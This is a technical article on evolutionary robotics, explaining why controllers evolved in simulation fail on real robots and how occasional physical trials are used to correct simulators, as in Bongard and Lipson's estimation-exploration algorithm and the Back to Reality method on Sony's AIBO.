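# Using occasional robot trials to correct a simulator or to penalise controllers that exploit its errors

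## Why controllers evolved in simulation fail on real robots

In evolutionary robotics, an automatic search loosely modelled on natural selection designs a robot's controller. The controller is the program, often a small neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The search needs thousands of attempts, so researchers usually run it in a simulator and copy the best controller to the robot at the end. That controller often performs badly on the real robot, a loss of performance known as the reality gap. One family of remedies tries to reduce the gap by running a few controllers on the real robot during the search. These runs are called physical trials.

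### How an evolutionary algorithm develops a controller

An evolutionary algorithm gives each candidate in a population a score, called its fitness, and makes the next generation from altered copies of the better ones. *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent* (Floreano and Mondada, 1994) applied this method to Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 55 mm across with eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects. Each controller was a neural network with one input per sensor and one output per wheel. A short list of numbers, made up of the connection strengths and the output units' thresholds, determined everything the controller did.

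The search began with 80 such lists filled at random. Each network in turn drove the robot for 80 motor actions of 300 milliseconds, and a workstation computed the fitness from the robot's own readings:

Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

Here V is the average speed of the wheels, Δv the difference between the two wheel speeds, and i the reading of the most active sensor, all scaled between 0 and 1. A robot scored well by moving fast, straight and clear of the walls, while one that spun on the spot scored close to zero. Fitter networks left more copies in the next generation. The program sometimes exchanged segments between two copies and added small random amounts to some of the numbers. By about the fiftieth generation, the best networks drove the robot smoothly round a narrow looping corridor without touching the walls.

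The evolutionary loop selects controllers by their score, regardless of how they achieve it. The evolved robots all drove with their better-equipped side in front, and they never went faster than 48 mm per second, although the motors allowed 80. Floreano and Mondada explain the modest speed by the sensors, which refreshed only every 300 milliseconds, so a faster robot would have hit walls before detecting them. The experimenters had not asked for either behaviour. The search had fitted the controller to physical details that were not written into the fitness function. When a simulator computes the fitness, the same process fits the controller to the details of the simulator.

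### Why selection favours the simulator's errors

Suppose that a controller x has a real fitness f_real(x), and that the simulator gives it

f_sim(x) = f_real(x) + e(x)

where e(x) is the simulator's error for that controller. Selection acts on the sum alone. A controller can rise in the ranking by doing the task well, or by doing something for which e(x) happens to be large and positive, and the more candidates the search goes through, the better its chance of coming upon the largest errors. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, observe that optimisation algorithms have no reason to avoid a badly modelled phenomenon that raises performance, whereas most engineers know roughly where their simulation tools go wrong and keep away from those cases. The outcome, as *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) describes it, is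 a robot finely tuned to the simulator, including the places where the simulator and the world disagree. The usual word for this is exploitation, though nothing more than selection on a wrong score is involved. Negative errors do a quieter kind of harm, because they make a good controller look poor and the search discards it.

Foot slippage is a standard example. A real foot sticks, slips and lifts off, its material deforms under load, and the friction changes with sliding speed. To save computing time, simulators replace this behaviour with a few contact points and a simplified friction rule. If the simulated foot grips when the leg pushes back hard at a shallow angle, the body shoots forward and the gait gets a high fitness score. On a laboratory floor, the foot may slide backwards and leave the robot roughly where it was. The gap between simulation and reality is larger for gaits that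 keep the robot off balance, because small inaccuracies grow quickly in an unstable system. In one test by Mouret and colleagues, a four-legged robot covered on average less than a third of the distance that the simulator had predicted.

A different problem arises when simulated sensors have no noise. The readings of a Khepera's infrared sensors vary even when the robot stands still. To approximate the variation he saw on the robot, Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, added random amounts of up to 50 units either way in his simulator. In a simulator without this noise, the same distance from a wall always produces the same reading. A network could then evolve to steer well in simulation by using a difference of three or four units between its left and right sensors, but noise would hide that difference on the robot.

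Modern robots have the same problems as the small robots of the 1990s. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of robot learning, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn that controllers can reach high scores in simulation by exploiting modelling inaccuracies. They call the mismatch between simulation and reality the "reality gap" and the resulting loss of performance the "performance gap". The causes they list include contact and friction, flexing parts, sagging battery voltage, wear and sensor errors.

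### Why the search does not simply run on the robot

Floreano and Mondada avoided the simulator's errors by evolving networks on a real robot, but this was slow. Each network drove the robot for 24 seconds, followed by 5 seconds of random wheel motion so that the next network did not inherit its position. A generation of 80 networks took about 39 minutes. The full run of 100 generations took 8,000 evaluations and 65 hours, for a task that a simple hand-designed circuit already solved fairly well.

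This was an easy case. The Khepera is small and sturdy enough to survive weeks of driving into walls, a cable supplied its power, and its fitness was calculated from its own sensors, so nobody had to stand by. In Floreano and Mondada's next experiment, described in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, the robot evolved to return to a charging area. This took ten days, even with a simulated battery that ran down in about 20 seconds. They estimated that the same run would have taken about six years with the real battery, which allowed 40 minutes of driving and took 30 minutes to charge. Jakobi calculated that a task involving a simple memory would need more than 17 months of continuous running on the robot, compared with about four hours on a workstation. Less robust machines also wear out or break during the clumsy early generations, and most need somebody to put them back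 at the start after each attempt.

### Remedies that need no trials during the search

The most obvious response is to build a more accurate simulator. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) cites an early recommendation to record samples from the real robot's sensors and build the simulated sensors from them. This works up to a point, but it assumes that the designer can tell beforehand which details will matter, can measure them, and has the computing power to simulate them. *Learning Directed Locomotion in Modular Robots with Evolvable Morphologies* (2020) names friction as one of the main causes of the gap between simulation and reality for modular robots, because it is hard to measure on the real surface and so hard to match in the simulator. The same robots also differed from their models in weight, and hand assembly introduced further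 errors. Mouret and colleagues point out that a simulation of fluids can run slower than the real thing, which removes the main reason for simulating.

Adding noise takes less work. Random disturbances on the simulated sensors and motors lower the score of any controller that needs exact values, such as the one steering by three or four units. Reports disagree on how much noise to add. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007), a review, describes early work in which too much noise was better than too little, because it favoured more general solutions. Jakobi reports the opposite from experiments he published with Husbands and Harvey in 1995, in which controllers evolved to use the surplus noise, scored reliably in simulation and failed badly on the robot. He attributes this to the surplus being at the same level in every simulated run, which let controllers rely on it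 like any other constant feature of the simulator. Noise of this kind also protects only against errors that behave like noise, not against constant ones such as a floor that is always more slippery than its model.

In Jakobi's own proposal, the minimal simulation, the designer picks a small set of interactions between robot and environment that suffice for the task and models them roughly. Everything else in the simulator is arbitrary, and the designer varies it at random from one simulated run to the next. Each controller's fitness is an average over several runs, so a controller that relies on the arbitrary parts does well in some runs and badly in others, and loses to one that ignores them. The designer also varies the modelled interactions, by smaller amounts, so that the winning controllers tolerate a rough model.

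The task with the 17-month estimate shows how far this can go. A Khepera drove up the stem of a T-shaped maze, passed a lamp on one side, and had to turn towards that side at the junction. Jakobi's simulator, about 300 lines of code, contained no junction. The virtual robot travelled down a plain corridor until the program lifted it out, turned it through 90 degrees and dropped it into the middle of a second plain corridor, facing the wall. The wall now behind it was wrong, since in the real maze the stem opens there. So Jakobi made the readings from that stretch of wall worthless: in some runs they were at maximum, in some low, in some random. The evolved network then made the correct turn in all 60 runs on the real robot, across three corridor widths. (Jakobi counted a run as successful if the robot did the task, whether or not its path resembled the simulated one.)

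The method assumes that the designer can name a sufficient set of interactions, find all the filler, and vary it without making the task too hard for any controller to evolve. Jakobi acknowledges that filler can be subtle and hard to spot. Mouret and colleagues object that he gave no general procedure for choosing what to vary and by how much, and that for legged robots it is hard to know where to begin. The objection seems right, at least for walking. A Khepera can find its way while ignoring the wall behind it, but walking depends on contact with the ground, which the simulator gets wrong.

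Current robot learning relies heavily on a closely related idea called domain randomisation, which trains one controller across many simulations that differ at random in properties such as friction, mass and sensor response. Simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors have made this practical. Aljalbout and colleagues list it among the techniques with which many projects have overcome the gap between simulation and reality, and they cite simulation-trained controllers that walk over difficult terrain and race drones faster than human champions. Failure on the real robot is therefore not inevitable. But domain randomisation also assumes that the real robot lies within or near the range of variation, and that one controller can do well over that whole range. Widening the range makes it more likely to cover the real robot, but also makes it harder to find a controller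 that does well throughout.

### Correcting the simulator or penalising its errors

None of these methods uses the robot until the search is over. If the budget allows a few physical trials during the search, each trial shows how one controller really behaves. The results can be used to change the simulator until it reproduces what the robot did, which is called simulator correction. Another option is to leave the simulator as it is and penalise controllers whose behaviour it probably mispredicts.

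An invented robot with one adjustable number, x, illustrates the difference. The value of x, from 0 to 1, sets how vigorously the legs swing, and the fitness is the distance walked in ten seconds. The disparity measures how far the real behaviour departs from the simulated behaviour, which here is the difference between the two distances.

| Leg swing x | Simulated distance (cm) | Real distance (cm) | Disparity (cm) |
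|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 140 | 20 | 120 |

A search in simulation alone settles on 0.9, and the robot walks 20 cm.

Simulator correction starts from the same failure, a physical trial at 0.9 that gives 20 cm where the simulator gave 140. The experimenter, or a second search, lowers the simulated friction until the two agree. Every gait uses the same floor, so this changes the whole curve of simulated distance. If friction was at fault, the false peak at 0.9 falls and the simulated distance at 0.6 rises towards its true value, perhaps because that gait is a shuffle that works only when the feet can slide. The next search finds that gait, and the robot walks 120 cm. But the error may have another source, such as legs that bend under load while the simulator treats them as rigid. In that case, the simulator matches the robot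 at 0.9 only because its friction value is wrong. It may no longer match well at 0.3, and the next search may find a new false peak.

A penalty leaves the simulator's friction unchanged. Trials at 0.3 and 0.9 yield disparities of 5 and 120, and a surrogate model, a quick approximation fitted to these measurements, predicts the disparity everywhere else. The search now favours gaits with a high simulated distance and a low predicted disparity, and it settles near 0.3, where the robot walks 95 cm. Both criteria are needed because the gait at 0.1 agrees perfectly with the simulator but hardly moves the robot. Nobody has to find the cause of the error at 0.9. However, the search still misses the gait at 0.6, because the simulator scores it poorly and a penalty can only make a score worse.

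The penalty therefore works only if the simulator is right about at least one good controller. Mouret and colleagues tested this on their four-legged robot, whose gait depended on only two numbers. They ran 5,500 gaits on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator, then mapped the fitness of both sets. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have a single important peak. The regions of high fitness overlapped at only one of the simulated peaks, but many gaits in the overlap walked well in both. This is good evidence for one robot with a very simple controller. Nobody could make such a map for a neural network with dozens of connections, so researchers have to take it partly on trust that a comparable overlap exists.

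Correcting a simulator works only if it has an adjustable part that corresponds to the real fault and a few trials are enough to identify that fault. Mouret and colleagues doubt that this is true in general, arguing that a rigid-body simulator is unlikely to model fluids well however much it is tuned. Correction is still the older of the two approaches. The 2007 review describes a system by Grefenstette and Ramsey that ran a simulator continuously on the robot itself. The system evolved control rules in the simulator, adjusted the simulator's parameters over time to match reality more closely, and replaced the active rules when new ones seemed likely to improve the robot's performance. Because the adjustment never stopped, it could also follow changes in the environment or in the robot's sensors and motors.

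## Evolving simulators that reproduce the robot's sensor data

Grefenstette and Ramsey's system could adjust its simulator because the robot's sensors directly detected what had changed, such as the speed of another robot it was chasing. Most simulator errors are harder to find. If a leg is heavier than it is in the simulator, no sensor measures the extra weight, and someone has to infer a possible cause from how the robot moved. Josh Bongard and Hod Lipson, both then at Cornell University, automated this inference with their estimation-exploration algorithm. One evolutionary search evolves controllers, and another evolves simulators, scoring each simulator by how closely it reproduces the target robot's sensor readings. The first tests date from 2004, and *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests* (Bongard and Lipson, 2005) gives the fullest account.

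### The loop

The experimenter supplies a rough simulator and a list of the quantities in it that may be wrong, such as the mass of each body part. A candidate simulator is the rough simulator with one particular set of values for those quantities. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. In the exploration phase, an evolutionary algorithm starts from random controllers and develops one that performs well in the current simulator.
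2. The best controller runs once on the target robot, and the program stores the sensor readings together with the controller.
3. In the estimation phase, a second evolutionary algorithm evolves candidate simulators. Each candidate runs every controller tried on the robot so far, and the candidates whose readings come closest to the robot's produce the next generation.
4. The simulator with the smallest error becomes the current one, and the loop returns to step 1.

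The loop ends when the robot performs well enough or the budget of trials runs out.

Step 3 gives every past trial the same weight as the latest one. Otherwise, a simulator could evolve to fit the newest trial better but an older one worse, and the search could cycle without making progress. With 20 stored controllers, each from one robot trial, 100 candidates and 30 generations, one estimation phase can take up to 60,000 simulated runs. The method saves trials on the robot, though Lipson, Bongard and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Robotics for Legged Machines*, accept that it may not be an efficient use of a computer.

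### Measuring a simulator's error

The first version of the algorithm compared only the distances that the robot and the simulation covered. Bongard and Lipson, in *Automated Robot Function Recovery after Unanticipated Failure or Environmental Change*, give the error of a candidate simulator g as

E(g) = (1/c) × Σᵢ |D_robot(i) − D_g(i)|

where c is the number of controllers tried so far, D_robot(i) is the distance the target robot walked with controller i, and D_g(i) is the distance in the candidate simulator. (Back to Reality, a later method, also corrects its simulator from differences in score.)

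This worked poorly because small differences grow quickly as a legged robot walks, so a candidate could have almost exactly the right fault and still behave quite differently from the target robot. Bongard and Lipson illustrated this with three simulated robots that shared a controller. Two had the same motor weakened, one by 10 per cent and the other by 20 per cent, and the third had a touch sensor that had half failed. The joint-angle readings of the two robots with the weak motor stayed close for about 250 time steps, while those of the robot with the faulty sensor diverged from them after about 50. Later in the run, all three signals were unrelated. The first readings are therefore much better evidence of which fault a robot has than the distance it has covered after 1,000 steps.

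Their second error measure, the rolling mean, uses only the beginning of each run. It compares the readings within a short window of time and then slides the window along:

d(i, j, k) = (1/w) × Σₜ |s_robot(i, j, t) − s_g(i, j, t)|, for t from k − w/2 to k + w/2

E(g) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ d(i, j, k) / [c × n × (h − w)]

Here s(i, j, t) is the reading of sensor j at time t under controller i, n is the number of sensors, w is the width of the window, k is its centre, and h is the length of the initial period that the measure uses. Bongard and Lipson set h to 20 time steps and w to 10, so they ignored the last 980 steps of every run. The measure also depends on the robot and the simulator starting in the same posture, which is harder to arrange with a physical robot than between two simulations.

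Another way to avoid the divergence is to ignore the order of the readings. In *Synthesizing Physically-Realistic Environmental Models from Robot Exploration*, Bongard simulated a wheeled robot driving over a field of boulders and recording how far its body tilted. When compared moment by moment, the tilt readings from two similar fields were no closer than those from two very different ones. Bongard then counted how long the body had spent at each combination of sideways and forward tilt, and these totals distinguished the fields. A search that used the totals found the correct boulder radius, 25 cm, but rarely the correct number of boulders. Even so, two of the inferred fields correctly predicted that the robot would begin to tip over at nine wheel revolutions per second. Bongard concluded that a model has to be right only for the kind of action it will be used to judge. These models left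 out the position of each boulder, so they could be used to set a safe speed but not to plan a path.

### Inferring masses and sensor delays

Bongard and Lipson first tried the whole loop on a four-legged robot with nine body parts, eight motorised joints, four touch sensors and four joint-angle sensors. A neural network with 68 connection strengths controlled it. The target robot was itself a simulation, a copy of the original with different body-part masses and delayed sensor signals. A candidate simulator therefore consisted of 17 numbers, nine for the masses and eight for the delays. A controller's fitness was the distance it moved the robot forward in 1,000 time steps. They ran the algorithm 50 times, going through the loop 20 times in each run.

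The search recovered the delays much better than the masses. In all 50 runs, the delay estimates moved towards the true values and agreed closely with one another, although they tended to be too long for one sensor. The estimated masses varied widely from run to run and came reasonably close to the true values for only two of the nine body parts. Bongard and Lipson explain this difference by what the sensors measure. A wrong delay in the simulator visibly shifts the sensor curve in time. Each mass affects the data only through the robot's movement, where its effect is mixed with those of the other eight masses. Some quantities have almost no effect on the data. If the robot drags a heavy leg along the ground, for example, the touch sensor on that leg is always on, so its readings don't show how late they arrive.

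Approximate masses were enough for controllers to transfer to the target robot. In one run that Bongard and Lipson picked at random, the first controller walked well in the original simulator but moved the target robot about aimlessly. The twentieth controller produced a hopping gait that covered about 6.5 metres both in the corrected simulator and on the target. Across all 50 runs, the target robot at first covered on average only half the simulated distance, but after about five rounds the difference was no longer statistically significant. When Bongard and Lipson evolved controllers directly on the target robot, the best averaged 5.3 metres after 600 evaluations, which the estimation-exploration algorithm matched with 20 trials.

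However, the conditions were very favourable. The target differed from the original simulator only in the 17 quantities that the search could change, so the search could always have produced a perfect simulator. On a real robot, the experimenter has to decide which quantities the search can change, and Bongard and Lipson admit that they made this choice by intuition. They also distinguish a model that reproduces a system's behaviour from one that captures its internal structure. The mass estimates show that a simulator can reproduce the behaviour fairly well without capturing the structure.

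### Diagnosing damage

The same loop can be used to identify what has broken. Each candidate simulator then describes up to four simultaneous faults, with four numbers per fault that set whether it is present, its type, the part it affects and its severity. The six types are a joint separating so that a body part falls off, a body part getting heavier, a motor weakening, a sensor failing, a joint jamming and the ground tilting sideways. Once the search finds a combination of faults that explains the sensor readings, the exploration phase evolves a new gait for a robot with those faults.

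Bongard and Lipson tested 13 situations, with ten runs of four trials each, on target robots that were also simulated. When they scored candidate simulators by distance alone, the robot did not recover in five situations, all of which involved partial damage such as a motor at half strength. With the rolling mean, it recovered in all five. In one typical run, an angle sensor had lost half its signal. After the first trial, the best candidate had the correct sensor failing by 78 per cent, but it also had a jammed joint, which the robot did not. After the second trial, it had the correct sensor failing by exactly 50 per cent and no other fault. By the fourth trial, the robot walked farther than it had before the damage. A run with the same fault that used the distance score did not find the cause in four trials.

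Bongard and Lipson suggest that the distance score gave the search too little gradient to follow. A new best candidate appeared at most four times in any estimation phase with the distance score, and up to 19 times with the rolling mean. A search can find the right diagnosis by luck when there are only a few possibilities, such as which of eight joints has separated. But a partial fault can have any severity, so the search needs a score that improves as candidates get closer to the correct value.

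Lipson and colleagues said that four or five trials were usually needed. In a longer series, with ten trials in each run, the robot recovered a significant amount of movement in ten of the 13 situations. In two of the other three, no combination of the six kinds of fault could describe the damage exactly. But the robot recovered some movement in another case that they could not describe exactly, so an approximate diagnosis can still be useful. How often it is useful on real robots is relevant to the wider objection that no simulator ever becomes accurate enough. T-Resilience, a later method, avoids diagnosis by searching for gaits that work on the damaged robot without correcting its model.

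The loop greatly reduced the number of trials needed. After a simulated robot broke a leg, about 1,500 evaluations directly on the damaged robot produced only half the distance that the loop reached with ten. Bongard and Lipson also cite an experiment by Mahdavi and Bentley on a physical robot, in which 400 trials over nearly seven hours restored 72 per cent of the original function. The two robots and their damage are too different for a direct comparison, and a simulated target has no noise, wear or slight variation in starting conditions.

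### Choosing the next trial by disagreement

In these robot experiments, each trial used the controller that had walked farthest in the current simulator. Bongard and Lipson relied on each new search to find a different gait, which would produce different data. But the fastest gait may not reveal the most about a simulator's errors, so the general form of their algorithm chooses trials to expose those errors. It keeps several candidate simulators that all fit the data so far, runs each possible test in all of them, and gives the target robot the test on which their predictions differ most. Because the predictions differ, at least some of the candidates must be wrong, and the robot's result shows which ones.

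Zykov, Bongard and Lipson, in *Co-evolutionary Variance Can Guide Physical Testing in Evolutionary System Identification*, measure disagreement by the variance of the predictions:

disagreement(test) = (1/v) × Σᵢ σ²(mᵢ₁, mᵢ₂, …, mᵢₙ)

Here v is the number of quantities predicted, mᵢₙ is the value that candidate simulator n predicts for quantity i, and σ² is the variance across the candidates.

In an invented example, a damaged four-legged robot stands leaning 6 degrees to the left. Three candidate simulators reproduce this lean exactly. In A, part of the left leg is missing. In B, the left knee is jammed in a bent position. In C, the motor in the left leg is weak and gives way under load. The robot could next stand with its legs farther apart, or raise its right leg to put more weight on the left one.

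| | Predicted lean, legs apart | Predicted lean, right leg raised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator A: missing part | 5° | 14° |
| Simulator B: jammed knee | 6° | 8° |
| Simulator C: weak motor | 7° | 20° |
| Variance | 0.7 | 24 |

The candidates predict nearly the same lean for the wider stance. If the robot took that stance and leaned 6 degrees, B would fit best, but a sensor error of one degree could produce the same reading if A or C were correct. The algorithm therefore has the robot raise its right leg. If the body then leans 9 degrees, A's prediction is off by 5 degrees, B's by 1 and C's by 11. The next estimation phase would favour simulators with a jammed knee and could adjust how far the knee is bent. Neither test makes the robot walk, which is why a search for informative trials may choose different ones from a search for good gaits.

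Bongard and Lipson tested this idea on a problem outside robotics. The search had to work out the hidden rules of 30 small abstract machines, each of which accepted or rejected strings of ten binary digits. Choosing strings by disagreement led to a perfect model in significantly fewer trials than choosing them at random for 21 of the machines, with no significant difference for the other nine. The method helped particularly with machines that gave nearly all strings the same answer, because random strings rarely produced the other answer. A robot fault that affects only an unusual posture is similarly hard to find with random trials.

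### Tests that are too hard for the models

The test that the models disagree about most is often also the hardest to explain. To check this, Zykov and colleagues evolved a set of models on one test, then continued the evolution separately with each of 500 random tests added. The best model afterwards tended to have a larger error when the models had disagreed more about the added test.

The search can stop if a new test is so hard that all the models fail about equally badly, because their scores then hardly distinguish a promising model from a useless one. Researchers call this disengagement, which happens when one of two populations evolving against each other gets so far ahead that the other can no longer improve. Bongard and Lipson had not observed it in their robot experiments, but in those they selected controllers for how far the robot walked and did not try to find difficult tests.

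Zykov and colleagues ran into the problem with a simulated double pendulum, in which one swinging rod hangs from the end of another. The models were systems of linear equations that had to approximate the pendulum's chaotic motion for a fifth of a second. Across ten runs, the tests on which the models disagreed most came too early. The models' error on the tests collected so far grew enormously, while their error on a separate set of tests did not improve.

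The remedy was to control the difficulty of the tests. After each successful round, the program saves the current models and tests. If the next test increases the error too much, the program restores the saved state, puts the difficult test in a "test bank", and looks for a replacement on which the models disagree less. When the models have improved, the program brings back the easiest test in the bank, using the recorded result instead of repeating the trial. In a run of 16 rounds on the pendulum, the error on the collected tests rose as data accumulated, then fell once the models had captured the general pattern. On another simulated system, with a different way of adjusting the difficulty, the method needed only slightly fewer trials than random testing. These results suggest that the remedy can work on equations, but Zykov and colleagues did not try it on a robot.

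### The loop on a physical robot

The first physical tests used static poses, which avoided the problem of diverging movements. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, in *Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities*, built a robot with a box-shaped body and four two-part legs. They locked its knees and had it take random poses, then read the sensors by hand. The error of a model for one pose was

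e = v + Σ |touch difference| + Σ |tilt difference| + 10 × |clearance difference|

The touch term covered the four feet, the tilt term covered two directions, measured in degrees, and clearance was the height of the body above the ground in metres. The speed v penalised simulated robots that did not come to rest. When a model was evaluated on several poses, its overall error was its largest error on any single pose, so small errors on the others could not offset it.

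When the body plan was known and only the leg lengths were missing, four poses were enough for fairly good estimates, provided the data included tilt. The task was much harder when the search also had to find where each leg part was attached and how its joint turned. After nine poses, only one of ten runs had all 12 of these details right.

In 2006, the same three researchers reported a fuller experiment on a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. The program started with no information about how the robot's parts were connected. The robot performed a random action and recorded its tilt, and the program evolved 15 candidate self-models (simulators of the robot's body). The program then searched for the action for which the candidates' predictions differed most, and the robot performed it. Each experiment allowed 16 actions.

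Two baseline methods used the same number of actions and about the same computing time, roughly 250,000 simulations. One collected data from 16 random actions before building any models. The other alternated between modelling and acting, as the full algorithm did, but chose each action at random. The researchers ran each method 30 times on the intact robot. They then removed the lower part of one leg and ran each method another 30 times, starting from the best earlier model and allowing only the limb sizes to change.

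| Result | Random actions first | Random action each round | Action chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct body plan, out of 30 runs | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| Mean model error before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Mean error in damaged leg's length | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

Alternating between modelling and random actions brought little benefit before the damage, so the improvement seems to come from how the actions were chosen. Chance could explain the difference between 13 and 8 correct body plans. The errors in centimetres are stronger evidence because they differ by much more than the variation between runs would suggest. Even with well-chosen actions, more than half the runs ended with the wrong body plan.

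The researchers then used a self-model to evolve 30 gaits and ran each one on the robot without further practice. The robot moved mostly forward, which it had not done with 30 random behaviours, but the distances did not match the predictions exactly. After the damage, a new gait evolved with a corrected model kept the robot moving forward. For these demonstrations, the researchers had chosen the self-model from the experiment, out of 30, whose final candidate models agreed most closely. Agreement was only a moderate guide to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.43 between disagreement and error. The chosen model took sixteen actions to produce, but a robot with time for only one such experiment could easily have ended up with a worse model.

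The researchers thought that friction was one likely reason why the walking robot departed from its predicted path. The actions used for modelling were, in Bongard's description, gentle rocking motions, and the candidate models differed in how the limbs were arranged but not in the properties of the floor. The experiment therefore corrected the simulator's model of the body and left errors in friction, one of the most common causes of the reality gap, uncorrected.

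A follow-up paper, *Action-selection and crossover strategies for self-modeling machines* (Bongard, 2007), reports a robot application in which the tests on which the self-models disagreed most did not provide the best training data, and develops other ways to choose tests. Bongard (2009) still used disagreement in a version for teams of robots, selecting the next action by how different the resulting poses were across the self-models. *Egocentric visual self modeling for autonomous robot dynamics prediction and adaptation* (2026) describes a robot with 12 powered joints that learns a self-model from its own visual input, without being given its body plan. The robot can detect a damaged component and adapt its movement, which was also the aim of the 2006 experiment.

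## Correcting the simulator from differences in score

The estimation-exploration algorithm needs a record of the robot's sensor readings, and the robot and the simulator have to start in the same posture. A fitness score is much easier to get. If the score is walking speed, a tape measure and a stopwatch are enough to measure it on the robot, and the evolutionary search has already calculated it in simulation. *UCHILSIM* (Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar, 2005) describes a method called Back to Reality, which corrects a simulator using only the difference between the two scores.

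### Anytime learning

The idea of revising a simulator while the robot is at work goes back to *An Approach to Anytime Learning* (Grefenstette and Ramsey, 1992). The system it introduced was tested on a game of cat and mouse, in which a tracker had to control its speed and direction to stay within a set distance of a target that moved at random.

A monitor compared measurable features of the surroundings with the corresponding values in the simulator. When they differed, the program changed the simulator and restarted the search. Correcting the simulator therefore only required copying in a measured number, and it was harder to decide when the surroundings had really changed.

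Back to Reality estimates quantities that the robot cannot sense, such as the grip of its feet on the carpet. It searches for values that make the simulated scores match the real ones.

### The Back to Reality loop

The method combines three learning processes: one for controllers in the simulator, one for controllers on the robot, and one for the simulator itself. In the walking experiment they fitted together as follows:

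1. An evolutionary algorithm develops gaits in the current simulator.
2. The best gaits run on the robot, and the experimenters record the real fitness of each.
3. A second evolutionary algorithm varies the simulator's parameters. Each candidate simulator runs the same gaits, and selection favours the candidates whose scores come closest to the real ones.
4. Meanwhile, the best gait continues to improve on the robot itself, through small changes and further physical trials.
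5. The improved gait goes back into the corrected simulator, where it seeds the next search.

The fourth step has no counterpart in the estimation-exploration algorithm, which uses the robot only to collect data. For this step, Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar used policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which they considered more suitable than an evolutionary algorithm because time on the robot was limited. The program tries several slight variations of a gait, estimates from their speeds which way to change each parameter, and adjusts the gait accordingly.

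The fitness of a candidate simulator g is an error to be minimised:

E(g) = ‖f_g − f_real‖

Here f_real is the list of speeds that the chosen gaits reached on the robot, and f_g is the list of speeds that the same gaits reach in simulator g. The double bars stand for a norm, a single number for the overall size of the differences. Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar do not specify which norm they used. The most common one squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root:

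E(g) = √[Σᵢ (f_g(i) − f_real(i))²]

### The simulator and its twelve parameters

UCHILSIM simulates the AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot dog, for a RoboCup league in which teams of AIBOs play football. It represents the robot as boxes and spheres connected by joints, and a standard physics library calculates the forces between them. Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar weighed the robot's parts to set the initial masses and assumed each part had uniform density.

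Twelve numbers could then evolve. Four were the masses of the head, neck, body and legs. Another four were friction, gravity, and how much a loaded foot slips in each of two directions. The last four were the leg motors' maximum torque and the three constants of the feedback rule that drives each joint towards its target angle.

Including gravity is odd, since its true value is well known. If the search moved it away from that value, the change would be compensating for an error somewhere else. Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar do not report the search's final values, so we cannot tell whether this happened.

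The simulator ran at about the speed of the real robot on a desktop computer of the time, so scoring one candidate simulator on ten 20-second gaits would have taken more than three minutes. Simulation spared the robot wear and the experimenters effort, but on a single computer it saved little time.

### Walking and kicking with the AIBO

Twenty numbers defined a gait. Most described the path of the front and rear feet through the air and its position relative to the body. The rest included the speed of the feet on the ground and the fraction of time each foot spent in the air. Fitness was the walking speed over a 20-second trial.

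Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar began the first search from a hand-tuned gait. The ten best gaits averaged 18 cm per second, and the best reached 20 cm per second on the robot. Before the correction, gaits scored higher in simulation than in reality, as expected when a search exploits a simulator's errors. The search for better simulator parameters reduced this difference to 2 cm per second.

Learning on the robot then raised the best gait's speed to 23.5 cm per second. The experimenters put this gait back into the corrected simulator and tried some of the resulting gaits on the robot. One of them averaged 24.7 cm per second.

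Of the 4.7 cm per second improvement over the first transferred gait, 3.5 came from learning directly on the robot and only 1.2 from the later search in the corrected simulator. Even that 1.2 is hard to attribute to the correction, because nobody ran the same search in the uncorrected simulator. The error remaining after the correction, 2 cm per second, was also large relative to the gain. If that figure was the average error per gait, the simulator could not reliably have ranked gaits that differed by 1.2, and the final trials on the robot effectively chose the gait. If it was the square root of the summed squared errors, the typical error per gait was nearer 0.6 cm per second, and the simulator was a better guide.

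Several other figures that would help to judge the method are missing from *UCHILSIM*, which refers readers to a companion paper for the full experimental conditions:

- the discrepancy before the correction, so the size of the improvement is unknown
- whether the average of 18 cm per second was measured in simulation or on the robot
- the population sizes and the number of simulated evaluations
- the number of physical trials, beyond the ten gaits used for the correction
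- any second correction of the simulator, which would show how the difference changed from one cycle to the next

The kicking experiment is harder to judge because Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar give no distances. They report that the kicks evolved from scratch, transferred directly to the robot at the end, and performed about as well as the best kicks in the league. Their later account, *Combining simulation and reality in evolutionary robotics* (Zagal Montealegre and Ruiz del Solar, 2007), again presents both behaviours as successful transfers and stresses that the simulator received no feedback except differences in fitness. Hausknecht and Stone (2010), in *Learning Powerful Kicks on the Aibo ERS-7*, add that each evolved kick consisted of four poses with 25 parameters each, and that the result was a falling kick similar to the most powerful ones of the time.

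Hausknecht and Stone improved their team's best hand-designed kick without a simulator, using fewer than 900 kicks on a real AIBO at about 500 an hour. The learned kick sent the ball 374 cm on average, compared with 322 cm for the original. A kick takes a few seconds and has an obvious score, so an AIBO can learn one without simulation, though a person had to put the robot back in position every time. Back to Reality may still have saved many trials by comparison, but it is impossible to tell how many without a count of its physical trials.

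### What a single score leaves open

A score avoids some of the problems of sensor data. Small differences in starting posture can make two recordings diverge within a second, while the average speed over 20 seconds may hardly change. The score also measures what the experimenter cares about, so a simulator that correctly predicts every gait's speed is good enough for choosing the fastest one, even if it gets the exact leg movements wrong.

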